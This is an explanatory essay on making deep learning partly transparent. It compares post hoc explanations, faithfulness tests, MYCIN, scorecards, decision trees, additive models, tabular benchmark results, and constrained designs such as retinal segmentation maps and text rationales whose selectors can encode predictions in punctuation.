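# Making deep learning partly transparent: constrained tasks, checkable intermediate results and evidence records

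## What does it mean for a deep learning system to be partly transparent?

A deep learning system is a program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as an X-ray or a page of text, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a yes-or-no decision. Users see the input and the output, but the numerical calculation between them is too long for even the developers to follow step by step. In a partly transparent system, a person can check some of that calculation. Developers make this possible by narrowing the network's task, by making it produce intermediate results with plain meanings, or by storing the evidence behind each decision. The natural standard of comparison is an inherently interpretable model, whose whole calculation is short and simple enough to read, such as a scorecard with eight lines or a decision tree three questions deep.

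### What a deep network computes

A deep network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or numerical codes for the words in a text. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The results go to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. If x is the list of inputs, W a layer's table of weights, b its constants and f the non-linear function, one layer computes f(Wx + b), and a three-layer network computes f(W₃ f(W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃). During training, a procedure compares the outputs with the right answers for many examples and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and the procedure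 doesn't assign them meanings.

Anyone who has the model file can print every weight, but a weight has no fixed effect. Take a unit that computes max(0, 0.8a − 1.5b + 0.2). When a is 1 and b is 0, the unit outputs 1.0, and any rise in a raises the output. When a and b are both 1, the sum is −0.5, so the unit outputs zero and a small change in a does nothing. The weight of 0.8 therefore describes the effect of a for some inputs but not others. *A Field Guide to Scientific XAI* (Quinn, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example, y = x + xz, in which z is irrelevant if x is zero and matters a great deal if x is large. In a deep network, a and b are themselves unnamed outputs of earlier units, and the weights number in the millions or billions. Quinn and colleagues attribute the opacity to a mismatch between these operations and reasoning on a human scale.

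### Transparency, explanation and faithfulness

Transparency is the degree to which a person can see and check how a system turns an input into an output. Researchers have used the word, and its near-synonym "interpretability", loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found papers that called their models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covered several distinct ideas. An explanation is an account that makes a model's workings clear to somebody, so whether it succeeds depends on the audience. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) include the audience in their definition in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. For example, a table of coefficients may explain a model to a statistician but not to a loan applicant.

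A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. The method might highlight the pixels whose change would most affect the output, fit a small linear model to the network's behaviour around one case, retrieve similar past cases, or train a second network to write a sentence of justification. These methods leave the predictive model unchanged, so it loses no accuracy, but the explanation may not match the model's actual calculation. Lipton notes that moving a single pixel can produce a very different highlight map, and that a network trained to imitate human explanations may write convincing ones that misdescribe the decision.

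An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the worst combination is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

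They also imagine a system that shows how easily plausibility and faithfulness get confused. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers, so better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Agreement with human annotators doesn't prove it either. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, lists overlap with the words that annotators marked as a measure of plausibility.

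Testing faithfulness is harder because there is no independent record of the model's "true" reasoning to compare with. One common test deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. Other tests make different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because different tests can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Researchers disagree most about language models' explanations of themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these explanations are doubtful because a model generates them by the same process as its answers, with no access to information about how that process ran. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Giving a model's self-explanations to other models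 improved their predictions of its behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models, the explanations fixed roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence that the explanations carry information about behaviour, but weaker evidence that they describe the computation, since a description can predict well without matching the mechanism.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that a method may be faithful enough for one task or kind of input and useless for another. Replying to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who had argued for "inherently interpretable" models over post hoc explanation, they add that somebody has to verify that such a model really is interpretable. Their example is attention weights, numbers inside a language network that set how strongly it draws on each word. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in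 explanation until experiments cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

### Lipton's three levels

How much of a model can a person actually grasp? Lipton distinguishes three ways of answering.

*Simulatability* applies to the whole model. It requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. A decision tree with three yes-or-no questions easily meets this standard, but a tree can be too large to meet it. A tree with thousands of branches may need only a dozen steps for any one case, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind.

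*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can put into words. For example, one node of a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Models that use anonymous or heavily processed variables as inputs are not decomposable, but a model can be decomposable even if it is far too large to simulate.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge on a unique solution, even on new data. Deep learning offers no such general guarantee. The guarantee is useful to someone who plans to retrain a model automatically every month, but it doesn't explain a particular output. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues instead use the term for a user's ability to understand how a model gets from input to output. They also treat the levels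 as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. In Lipton's account, a model can meet one level without meeting the others.

Credit scoring shows why the distinctions matter in practice. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and gave interpretability as a reason. Each factor had a clear meaning, such as the average age of an applicant's accounts, the debt ratio or the number of late payments. A deep network can take in an applicant's payslips and bank statements directly, before anyone has reduced them to factors like these.

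### One loan application, three designs

Suppose a bank trains a network on past loan files. An applicant submits payslips, bank statements and a letter from her employer, and the network outputs only "decline". From this output, the loan officer can't tell whether the network responded to the applicant's income, the postcode on the letterhead or the quality of the scan.

The bank can start by narrowing the task. It retrains the network to extract only monthly take-home pay and monthly debt payments, and leaves the decision to an employee-written rule that declines the application if debt payments exceed 40 per cent of take-home pay. The postcode can now affect the outcome only through those two figures. This is an improvement, but a network that tends to misread one employer's payslips will still disadvantage everyone who works there. And if the network passes the figures straight to the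 program that applies the rule, the officer still sees only "decline", not the figures or how the network arrived at them.

In the next version, the system displays the figures before the rule runs. This makes them an intermediate output, a result between input and final answer that a person or a program can inspect. The officer sees take-home pay of 2,150 and debt payments of 980, a ratio of 45.6 per cent. She checks the payslips and finds that the pay is 2,510; the network had swapped two digits. She corrects the figure, the rule runs again, the ratio comes to 39.0 per cent and the application passes. She still cannot see how the network arrived at 2,150 or which page it used. If the file holds several payslips with different totals, she has to find the right one herself.

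A further version stores the source passage with each figure, such as "Net pay 2,510.00" on page 2. The check now takes seconds, and a colleague can repeat it a year later if the applicant complains. But a stored passage does not prove that the network used it. The network could have taken the figure from the bank statements even though the system cited the payslip. The record also omits pages that contributed no figure, such as a payslip from a second job that would have changed the result.

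Each of these designs has one completely open component. The officer could apply the 40 per cent rule by hand. But the rule doesn't include a reason for setting the threshold at 40 rather than 35, and builders of AI systems encountered that kind of gap long before deep learning.

### MYCIN and the reasons behind rules

A group at Stanford University developed the program MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from human experts. One rule was that a round, Gram-negative organism is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8 out of 1. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the facts its rules required, and prompted the doctor for any that were missing.

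Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how MYCIN explained its reasoning. As it ran, MYCIN built a "history tree" of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried, recording which rules had failed and at which clause. When the program asked a question, a doctor could type WHY, and it would print in English the rule that had prompted the question. Typing WHY again moved up the tree to the goal that rule served, while HOW moved down to the grounds for an established fact. In one session, the doctor asks HOW the program established that the organism is Gram-negative, and it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

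According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the explanation feature grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule in program code. In a later survey of 200 physicians, high-quality explanation ranked as the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

MYCIN's answers were strictly faithful, since the program printed the rules it had used. William Clancey then tried to teach medical students with those rules. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article he published in 1983, describes what was missing. One rule forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. Neither fact is in the rule base, so a student could not learn the reason by typing WHY, even repeatedly.

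The order of MYCIN's questions had the same defect. If the program asked about alcoholism before steroids, the reason might be only that somebody had entered one rule before the other. When an expert had deliberately ordered the conditions within a rule, the program had no record of why. Clancey adds that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, so the experts were not simply leaving steps out.

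Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) had come to see such a justification as a design rationale, a record of what had gone wrong when earlier versions were used. The bank's record might note that too many borrowers defaulted when the limit was 45 per cent. He had also come to think that whether a program is a "glass box" depends on the practices of the people around it as well as on the program itself.

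### Does the kind of method settle the matter?

By the 2010s many researchers believed that capable methods were the least transparent. Luke Muehlhauser summarised this view in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with logic-based systems and decision trees at the transparent end and neural networks at the other. He agreed that a logical system with 200 rules might be easier to inspect than a Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but he doubted that this would still hold with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes, since a person can at least query the Bayesian network for its estimate on a given point. He also asked how much of a system's transparency came from the interface people used to inspect it. Lipton later argued that a large enough linear model or rule list can be less transparent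 than a compact neural network.

The old ordering also ranks whole methods, whereas the bank's system combines two. Quinn and colleagues use "modularity" for designs that break a large model into smaller parts with separate roles. They list it alongside constraint, which limits the operations or connections a network may use. The transparency of a combined system depends on which part does the difficult work. In the loan case, the rule is trivial and nearly all the difficulty lies in reading the documents, which the network still does in a way nobody can follow.

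## What can be read in a linear model or decision tree that cannot be read in a deep network?

The 40 per cent rule in the loan example came from an employee. A bank can also use a training procedure to learn a rule from past loans, and can keep that rule short enough to read by restricting its form. The usual forms are the scorecard, the shallow decision tree and the additive model.

### A scorecard with two lines

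In a lending model, the weighted sum that logistic regression computes is the log-odds of default: the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the borrower defaults. Suppose that training on past loans produces this model:

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.9 × missed payments + 2.0 × debt-to-income ratio

An applicant with two missed payments and a ratio of 0.5 has log-odds of −3.0 + 1.8 + 1.0 = −0.2. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds z into a probability, here about 45 per cent. With one fewer missed payment, the log-odds fall to −1.1 and the probability to about 25 per cent. Unlike the weights inside a deep network, the weight on missed payments has a fixed effect. Each missed payment adds 0.9 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5, whatever the applicant's debts.

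This lets the bank work out its decision for every possible applicant in advance. Suppose it declines applicants whose probability of default exceeds 30 per cent (log-odds of about −0.85). Solving for the ratio shows that an applicant with no missed payments passes with a ratio up to 1.08, an applicant with one missed payment passes up to 0.63, and an applicant with two passes up to 0.18. Anyone with three or more fails, even with no debt.

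They also show the declined applicant what would have changed the result. She would have needed a ratio of 0.18 instead of 0.5, or proof that one of the missed payments was a bookkeeping error. If the bank decides that automatic refusal after three missed payments is too harsh, it can cap the number it counts at two. The bank can tell in advance that this edit changes the result only for applicants with three or more missed payments and a ratio of no more than 0.18, who would now pass.

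With only two inputs, the bank could also get much of this from a deep network by trying a grid of values and tabulating the outputs. But twenty inputs with ten possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to try. If a model only adds up a separate contribution from each input, 200 numbers and a constant are enough to calculate its output for every combination.

Doctors and criminologists have long used scorecards with whole-number points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a five-line example that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Four lines add a point each, including one for having at least two prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release. The fifth subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A score of 0 means a risk of 26.9 per cent, a score of 1 means 50 per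 cent and a score of 4 means 95.3 per cent.

A learning algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the lines and the points. It looks for whole-number weights between −10 and 10 that minimise

average prediction loss + λ × (number of non-zero weights)

The constant λ is the penalty for each extra line, so a line is included only if it reduces the loss by more than λ. Finding the best combination of lines is computationally hard. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is much easier but, according to Rudin, tends to give inaccurate scorecards. One of her collaborators had spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand.

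### Trees and additive models

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions and gives every case in the same final group, or leaf, the same prediction. A small lending tree might test whether the applicant has missed two or more payments and, only if so, whether the debt ratio exceeds 0.3. As a formula, the prediction for applicant x is Σ cₖ · 1[x is in leaf k], where cₖ is the default rate among past borrowers in leaf k and the bracket equals 1 for the applicant's leaf and 0 for the others. The answers along the path to the leaf are the complete reason for the prediction. In this tree, debt matters only for applicants who have missed two or more payments, a rule the two-line scorecard can't express.

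A rule list is a decision tree in which each test either gives a prediction or leads to the next test. Rudin's best-known example, produced by the CORELS algorithm, predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, she reports that this list was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score risk from more than 130 factors.

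The comparison has limited relevance to deep learning because COMPAS is a questionnaire-based score designed by experts, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The example shows that a secret model can be needlessly complicated, but not that three rules can match a neural network.

A generalized additive model replaces the scorecard's fixed weights with curves:

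log-odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each f is a curve for one input, fitted to the data during training. The curve for the debt ratio might stay flat up to 0.3 and then climb steeply, which a single weight cannot represent. The bank can print every curve and read off what each input contributed to a decision. This form loses accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs (*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, 2026). For example, if missed payments matter only when they are recent and the applicant has no savings, no sum of one-variable curves can capture that.

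Being able to read a contribution matters most when the data are misleading. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. In an additive model, asthma has its own term, which a doctor can spot and set to zero, whereas in a deep network somebody would have to suspect the problem and test for it.

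### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation of a deep network must sometimes disagree with the network. If the explanation reproduced every output by the same calculation, it would be the network itself, and nobody would need the original. When a simpler explanation agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time, its user doesn't know which cases fall in the other 10 per cent.

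A stand-in model can also match the original's outputs while relying on different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not use race at all. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a stand-in model can use race to imitate a score calculated without it.

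The argument works well against explanations that are stand-in models, but less well against narrower claims such as "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified." Such a claim can be exactly true of a deep network, and the bank can check it by running the network again. Rudin accepts this but doubts that such claims are enough, because the smallest change that matters differs from person to person and the claims don't show a judge or loan officer how to weigh facts outside the database. She also concludes that people who can't trust the explanation can't trust the model. That goes too far because, as Lipton points out, if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, high enough accuracy can justify it without any explanation.

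She also makes the empirical claim that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, and writes that she has not met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. The organisers of a 2018 FICO contest asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's group instead submitted an additive model, which won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between interpretable and black-box models on the contest data.

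She offers a technical reason why this might happen often. For a given dataset, take all the models whose error is within some small margin ε of the best one:

Rashomon set = {f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}

The Rashomon set, the group of models that predict about equally well on a dataset, is named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set can be large because data are finite and noisy. For example, an accuracy of 80 per cent measured on 1,000 loans has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two models could easily be chance. Rudin argues that if the set contains many different models, it probably contains a simple one. She presents this as a theory with some indirect support, chiefly that very different algorithms often score about the same on one dataset. The theory doesn't guarantee that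 a simple model exists for any particular problem, and finding one may take a lot of computing.

When a Rashomon set is large, two equally accurate scorecards can use different inputs and disagree about the same applicant. The bank can tell her exactly why its scorecard declined her, but its choice of that scorecard over one that would have accepted her may have been nearly arbitrary.

### How much accuracy does a simple model give up on tables?

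Older comparisons supported Rudin's view. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reached more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of readable models, states that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each named feature.

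*TabArena* (2025) provides a tougher test. It is a continuously updated benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, which its makers picked from 1,053 candidates, according to *TabPFN-2.5* (2025). It ranks methods by Elo rating, the system that chess players use. As *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains, 1,000 points match a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings. A method with rating A should beat one with rating B on a share 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) of the datasets. These are some of the 2025 results, with each method tuned and averaged over several versions:

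| Method | Type | Elo | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | additive model | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | weighted sum | 919 | 30.6% |

Boosted trees are long sequences of small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it, so nobody can read the whole model. By the Elo formula, LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, should beat the additive model on about 80 per cent of datasets and the linear model on about 97 per cent. These rates are hard to reconcile with the claim that all methods perform alike. However, they count narrow wins the same as wide ones, and the additive model ranks well above the default random forest. Much of the loss in performance comes from restricting a model to straight lines.

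*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable models on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best at predicting quantities. Models explicitly kept sparse took significantly longer to train.

The best opaque methods have meanwhile improved. For years tree ensembles beat deep learning on tables. *TabPFN* (2025) describes a network that challenged them, a "tabular foundation model". Its developers claimed that it outperformed all earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Developers train such a network once, on a huge number of mostly artificial tables. A bank then gives it past loans and new applications together, and it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. In leaderboard results from October 2026, which *TabAbax* (2026)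 reproduces, the foundation model TabFM had a rating of 1,781 on TabArena's 51 datasets and LightGBM had 1,411, a gap equivalent to TabFM winning on about 89 per cent of them. (The ratings aren't comparable with the 2025 table, because the field of competitors has changed.) The advantage was smaller on a broader suite of 142 datasets, where another foundation model, Causilo, had 1,329 and LightGBM 1,150. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) ranks two newer foundation models, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, highest for classification.

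Models like the TabAbax classifier are harder to read than boosted trees. TabAbax has nearly 29 million parameters, none of which refers to loans, and every prediction depends on the bank's whole table of past borrowers.

In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid; guessing gives 0.5. The foundation model TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764, and CatBoost, the best boosted-tree method, averaged 0.750. In a separate test with samples of 750 loans, TabPFN-3 reached 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. On these small samples, logistic regression, the readable model, was almost level with boosted trees and 0.027 behind the best network.

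Logistic regression also predicted the default rate more accurately, which matters to lenders. Its average predicted rate was off by 0.08 percentage points, whereas TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 points on average. A bank can correct that error with a separate calibration step.

The same researchers found a much larger gap when they predicted how much of a defaulted loan the bank would lose. With 130 past cases, TabPFN-3 explained about 45 per cent of the variation in losses, and linear regression explained 17 per cent. A lender that used a readable model for both tasks would give up little accuracy when approving loans but a lot when estimating losses.

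One of Rudin's best points is that reading a model can help people improve its data, a benefit that benchmarks miss because they hold the data fixed. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The large improvements came when the team read its models, noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced, and rebuilt the inputs.

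### Images and text

Simple models have no comparable record on raw images. A chest X-ray might have a million pixels, and a linear model gives each pixel one weight. The pixel in row 200, column 300 may fall on a rib in one patient and on the lung in another, but a bright value there adds the same amount to the score. Similarly, a model that adds up weights for individual words gives "employed" the same weight in "currently employed" and "no longer employed". A deep network combines neighbouring pixels or words before it weighs them. Baesens and colleagues describe deep learning as the uncontested state of the art for both images and text.

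Rudin agrees that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that classifying an image from only a few of its pixels would make no sense. For images, she proposes a deep network with an added layer that compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. A weighted sum of the similarities decides the class. She reports accuracy close to that of the original networks without the added layer. A reader can follow the sum, but a deep network still computes the similarities.

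Flaws are harder to notice in a model that people cannot read. Rudin describes a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to use the word "portable", which some X-ray machines print on the image. The word indicates the type of equipment, not the condition of the patient's lungs. A scorecard could use that clue only if it had a line for it, and a radiologist would probably ask why that line was included.

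### When a simple model is hard to read

Lipton argues that linear models "are not strictly more interpretable" than deep networks. A linear model loses simulatability when it has too many inputs and decomposability when those inputs are heavily processed, and Lipton thinks builders often can't avoid the processing. Deep networks can start from raw data, whose meaning is plain, while linear models often need elaborate hand-made features to come close in accuracy. In his own work with hospital records, linear models approached a deep network's performance only with such features.

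This is a good argument against assuming that every linear model is readable. It is a weaker defense of deep networks, because understanding the input doesn't make the next fifty layers of arithmetic easier to follow. It also does little to weaken Rudin's position, because she asks for a small number of meaningful inputs and counts finding them as part of the work.

Correlated inputs can make weights misleading even in small models. Suppose the bank adds "late-payment letters sent" to its scorecard, and it has always sent exactly one letter per missed payment. A weight of 0.9 on missed payments and 0 on letters then gives the same predictions for every past loan as weights of 1.5 and −0.6. Someone reading the second version would conclude that letters make borrowers safer. If the bank stops sending letters, the two versions will start to give different predictions for new applicants. Lipton's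 example is flu vaccination, whose weight in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. In both examples, the weight correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about borrowers or patients.

Decision trees become unreadable as they grow. Each extra level of conditions can double the number of leaves, so a tree with three levels has at most 8 leaves and a tree with ten has at most 1,024. Standard methods add conditions one at a time without looking ahead, and Rudin writes that they might use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy.

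Applicants can also use a readable model to work out how to raise their scores, either honestly or by gaming it. Lipton notes that borrowers can lower the debt ratio in their credit file by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. Rudin replies that a score open to such tricks was badly designed, since raising it should require becoming a better risk. That may be the right goal, but a lender with a few dozen available inputs can't always find ones that change only through honest improvement.

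### Do people notice a clear model's mistakes?

A model can be easy to read without its users making good use of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model:

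price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw this formula with its weights, and others saw only the model's prediction. Two more groups were split the same way for a version with eight inputs. All four groups saw the same apartments and, after rounding, nearly always the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to these four groups or a fifth group that had no model.

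The researchers included apartments whose prices the formula would get badly wrong. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives $1,516,000. The formula adds value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

People who saw the two-input formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, but they followed them no more closely. The groups with a model did better than the group without one, and would have done better still by copying the model's predictions. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American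 levels, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, about 1,000 participants priced all the apartments themselves before they heard of any model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers had kept people from noticing the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They tested this on 800 more people by warning half of them about it. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less. Among those who were warned, the researchers found no significant difference between the clear and the black-box presentation, and both groups moved further from the bad predictions.

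The participants were laypeople working quickly on one kind of problem, and the effect appeared for a few apartments chosen to be unusual. A loan officer who uses one scorecard for years might do better. But the experiments do rule out the assumption that showing people a correct, two-line formula is enough to help them catch its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases automatically and hiding the weights until a user asks for them.

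The researchers could see from the formula's large weight on bathrooms that extra bathrooms in a small apartment would produce an absurd price. They chose their test cases accordingly. The participants could see the same weight, but they were pricing one apartment at a time, and nobody had asked them to look for inputs that would break the model.

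## How much is gained by narrowing what the network is allowed to do?

Linear models and small decision trees are easy to inspect but do poorly on raw images and text. Designers who want some of that transparency can keep the deep network and restrict what it does or sees. The network might only describe an image, leaving the diagnosis to a later stage, or it might see only a few sentences of a document. Each limit rules out certain influences on the result.

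### A map of the eye before the diagnosis

In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (2018), De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues split the reading of three-dimensional eye scans between two networks. The first gives each point in the scan one of 15 labels, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and faults in the image. The labels form a coloured map that an eye doctor can compare with the scan. The second network receives only this map, estimates the probability of several diseases and recommends one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

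People labelled about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans by hand to train the first network. The second network learned from maps that the first had made from 14,884 scans with known outcomes.

The system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5 per cent of 997 new patients. The two best of eight human experts had error rates of 6.7 and 6.8 per cent when they saw only the scan, not significantly different from the system's, and the other six did significantly worse. Five of the eight came close to the system's performance when they also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

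The map helped the researchers find and fix a failure on scans from another manufacturer's machine. On these scans, the error rate rose to 46.6 per cent across 116 patients. The maps showed that the first network had labelled unfamiliar-looking structures as extra layers of the retina. The system runs five separately trained copies of that network, which normally produce similar maps wherever the image is clear, but their maps of these scans were very different. The researchers added 152 hand-labelled scans from the new machine and retrained only the first network, so they needed no new scans labelled with the correct referral. Errors fell to 4 in 116, or 3.4 per cent.

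The restriction prevents the second network from responding to anything missing from the map, such as image texture peculiar to one brand of scanner, but the map itself can still be wrong. The second network is also a deep network, so no one can follow how it gets from the map to a referral. A doctor can see fluid beneath the retina on the map and "urgent" on the screen, but not how much the fluid contributed to that decision. In the loan example, by contrast, the officer could apply the final rule by hand.

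### A classifier that sees only a few words

Designers can limit a text classifier to a rationale, a part of the input that another model selects. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together on beer reviews. The first, called the generator, reads the whole review and selects which words to keep. The second receives only those words and estimates the reviewer's rating. For a five-star rating of a beer's appearance, a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

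Nobody tells the selector which words to keep. Training minimises this cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped)

The squared error penalises rationales that leave out what the predictor needs, the λ₁ term penalises long ones and the λ₂ term penalises scattered ones. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when testing rationale quality. With that setting, six consecutive words from the middle of a review add 6λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 10λ₁ to the penalty, while six isolated words add 6λ₁ + 12λ₂ = 30λ₁. Because each word is either selected or not, training can't adjust a selection in small steps. Instead, it samples several selections and makes those with a lower total penalty more likely.

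The test set contained about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the topic of each sentence. Of the words selected to predict the appearance rating, 96.3 per cent came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1 per cent for smell and 80.2 per cent for palate. Selecting words by another network's attention weights gave 80.6 per cent for appearance, 88.4 per cent for smell and 65.3 per cent for palate. The researchers had first filtered the training reviews, because a beer rated highly for one quality is usually rated highly for the others, so a model can predict the appearance rating from words about smell. These percentages all measure agreement with human annotators, so they show that the rationales are plausible.

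Joint training turned out to be unstable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, repeated it from five random starting points, and on one sentiment task the score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

1. An ordinary classifier learns the task from full texts.
2. A scoring method, such as the classifier's attention weights, rates the importance of each word, and the system keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring passage.
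3. A new classifier learns the task from these extracts alone and makes the final predictions.

The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, since its predictions play no part in the final answer.

In both designs, the predictor can't use text it never receives. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, a 2025 paper on a newer version of the method, concludes that "the selected words were responsible for the classification". This is true of the predictor but too strong for the whole system, because the selector has read all the text. Jain and colleagues concede that their method can't readily explain why it selected a particular rationale, and that they don't clearly understand how the predictor uses that rationale.

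### A comma for every positive review

Suppose a selector passes on one comma from each hotel review it classifies as positive and one full stop from each it classifies as negative. Given "The staff were rude at first, but they fixed everything and I would go back," it classifies the review as positive and passes on the comma. The predictor has learned that a comma means positive, so it outputs "positive". If the selector classifies 95 of 100 reviews correctly, the pair is right 95 per cent of the time. The predictor receives only punctuation, so the guarantee that it uses only the selected text holds, but the user learns nothing about why the review was classified as positive.

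The cost function above even favours this arrangement, because an isolated comma adds a penalty of λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 5λ₁, half that of the six-word phrase, and the prediction is just as accurate.

A code of this kind emerged in a 2019 experiment, described in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023), in which the selector also received a label from a classifier that had read the full text. The selector and predictor came to use a full stop for positive and a comma for negative. Because the experimenters had given the selector the answer, this shows that training can produce such a code, but not that it often does. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show more generally in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that popular methods that train a selector and a predictor together allow the selection to encode the prediction. The problem persists, and *Boosting Explainability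 through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several attempted remedies.

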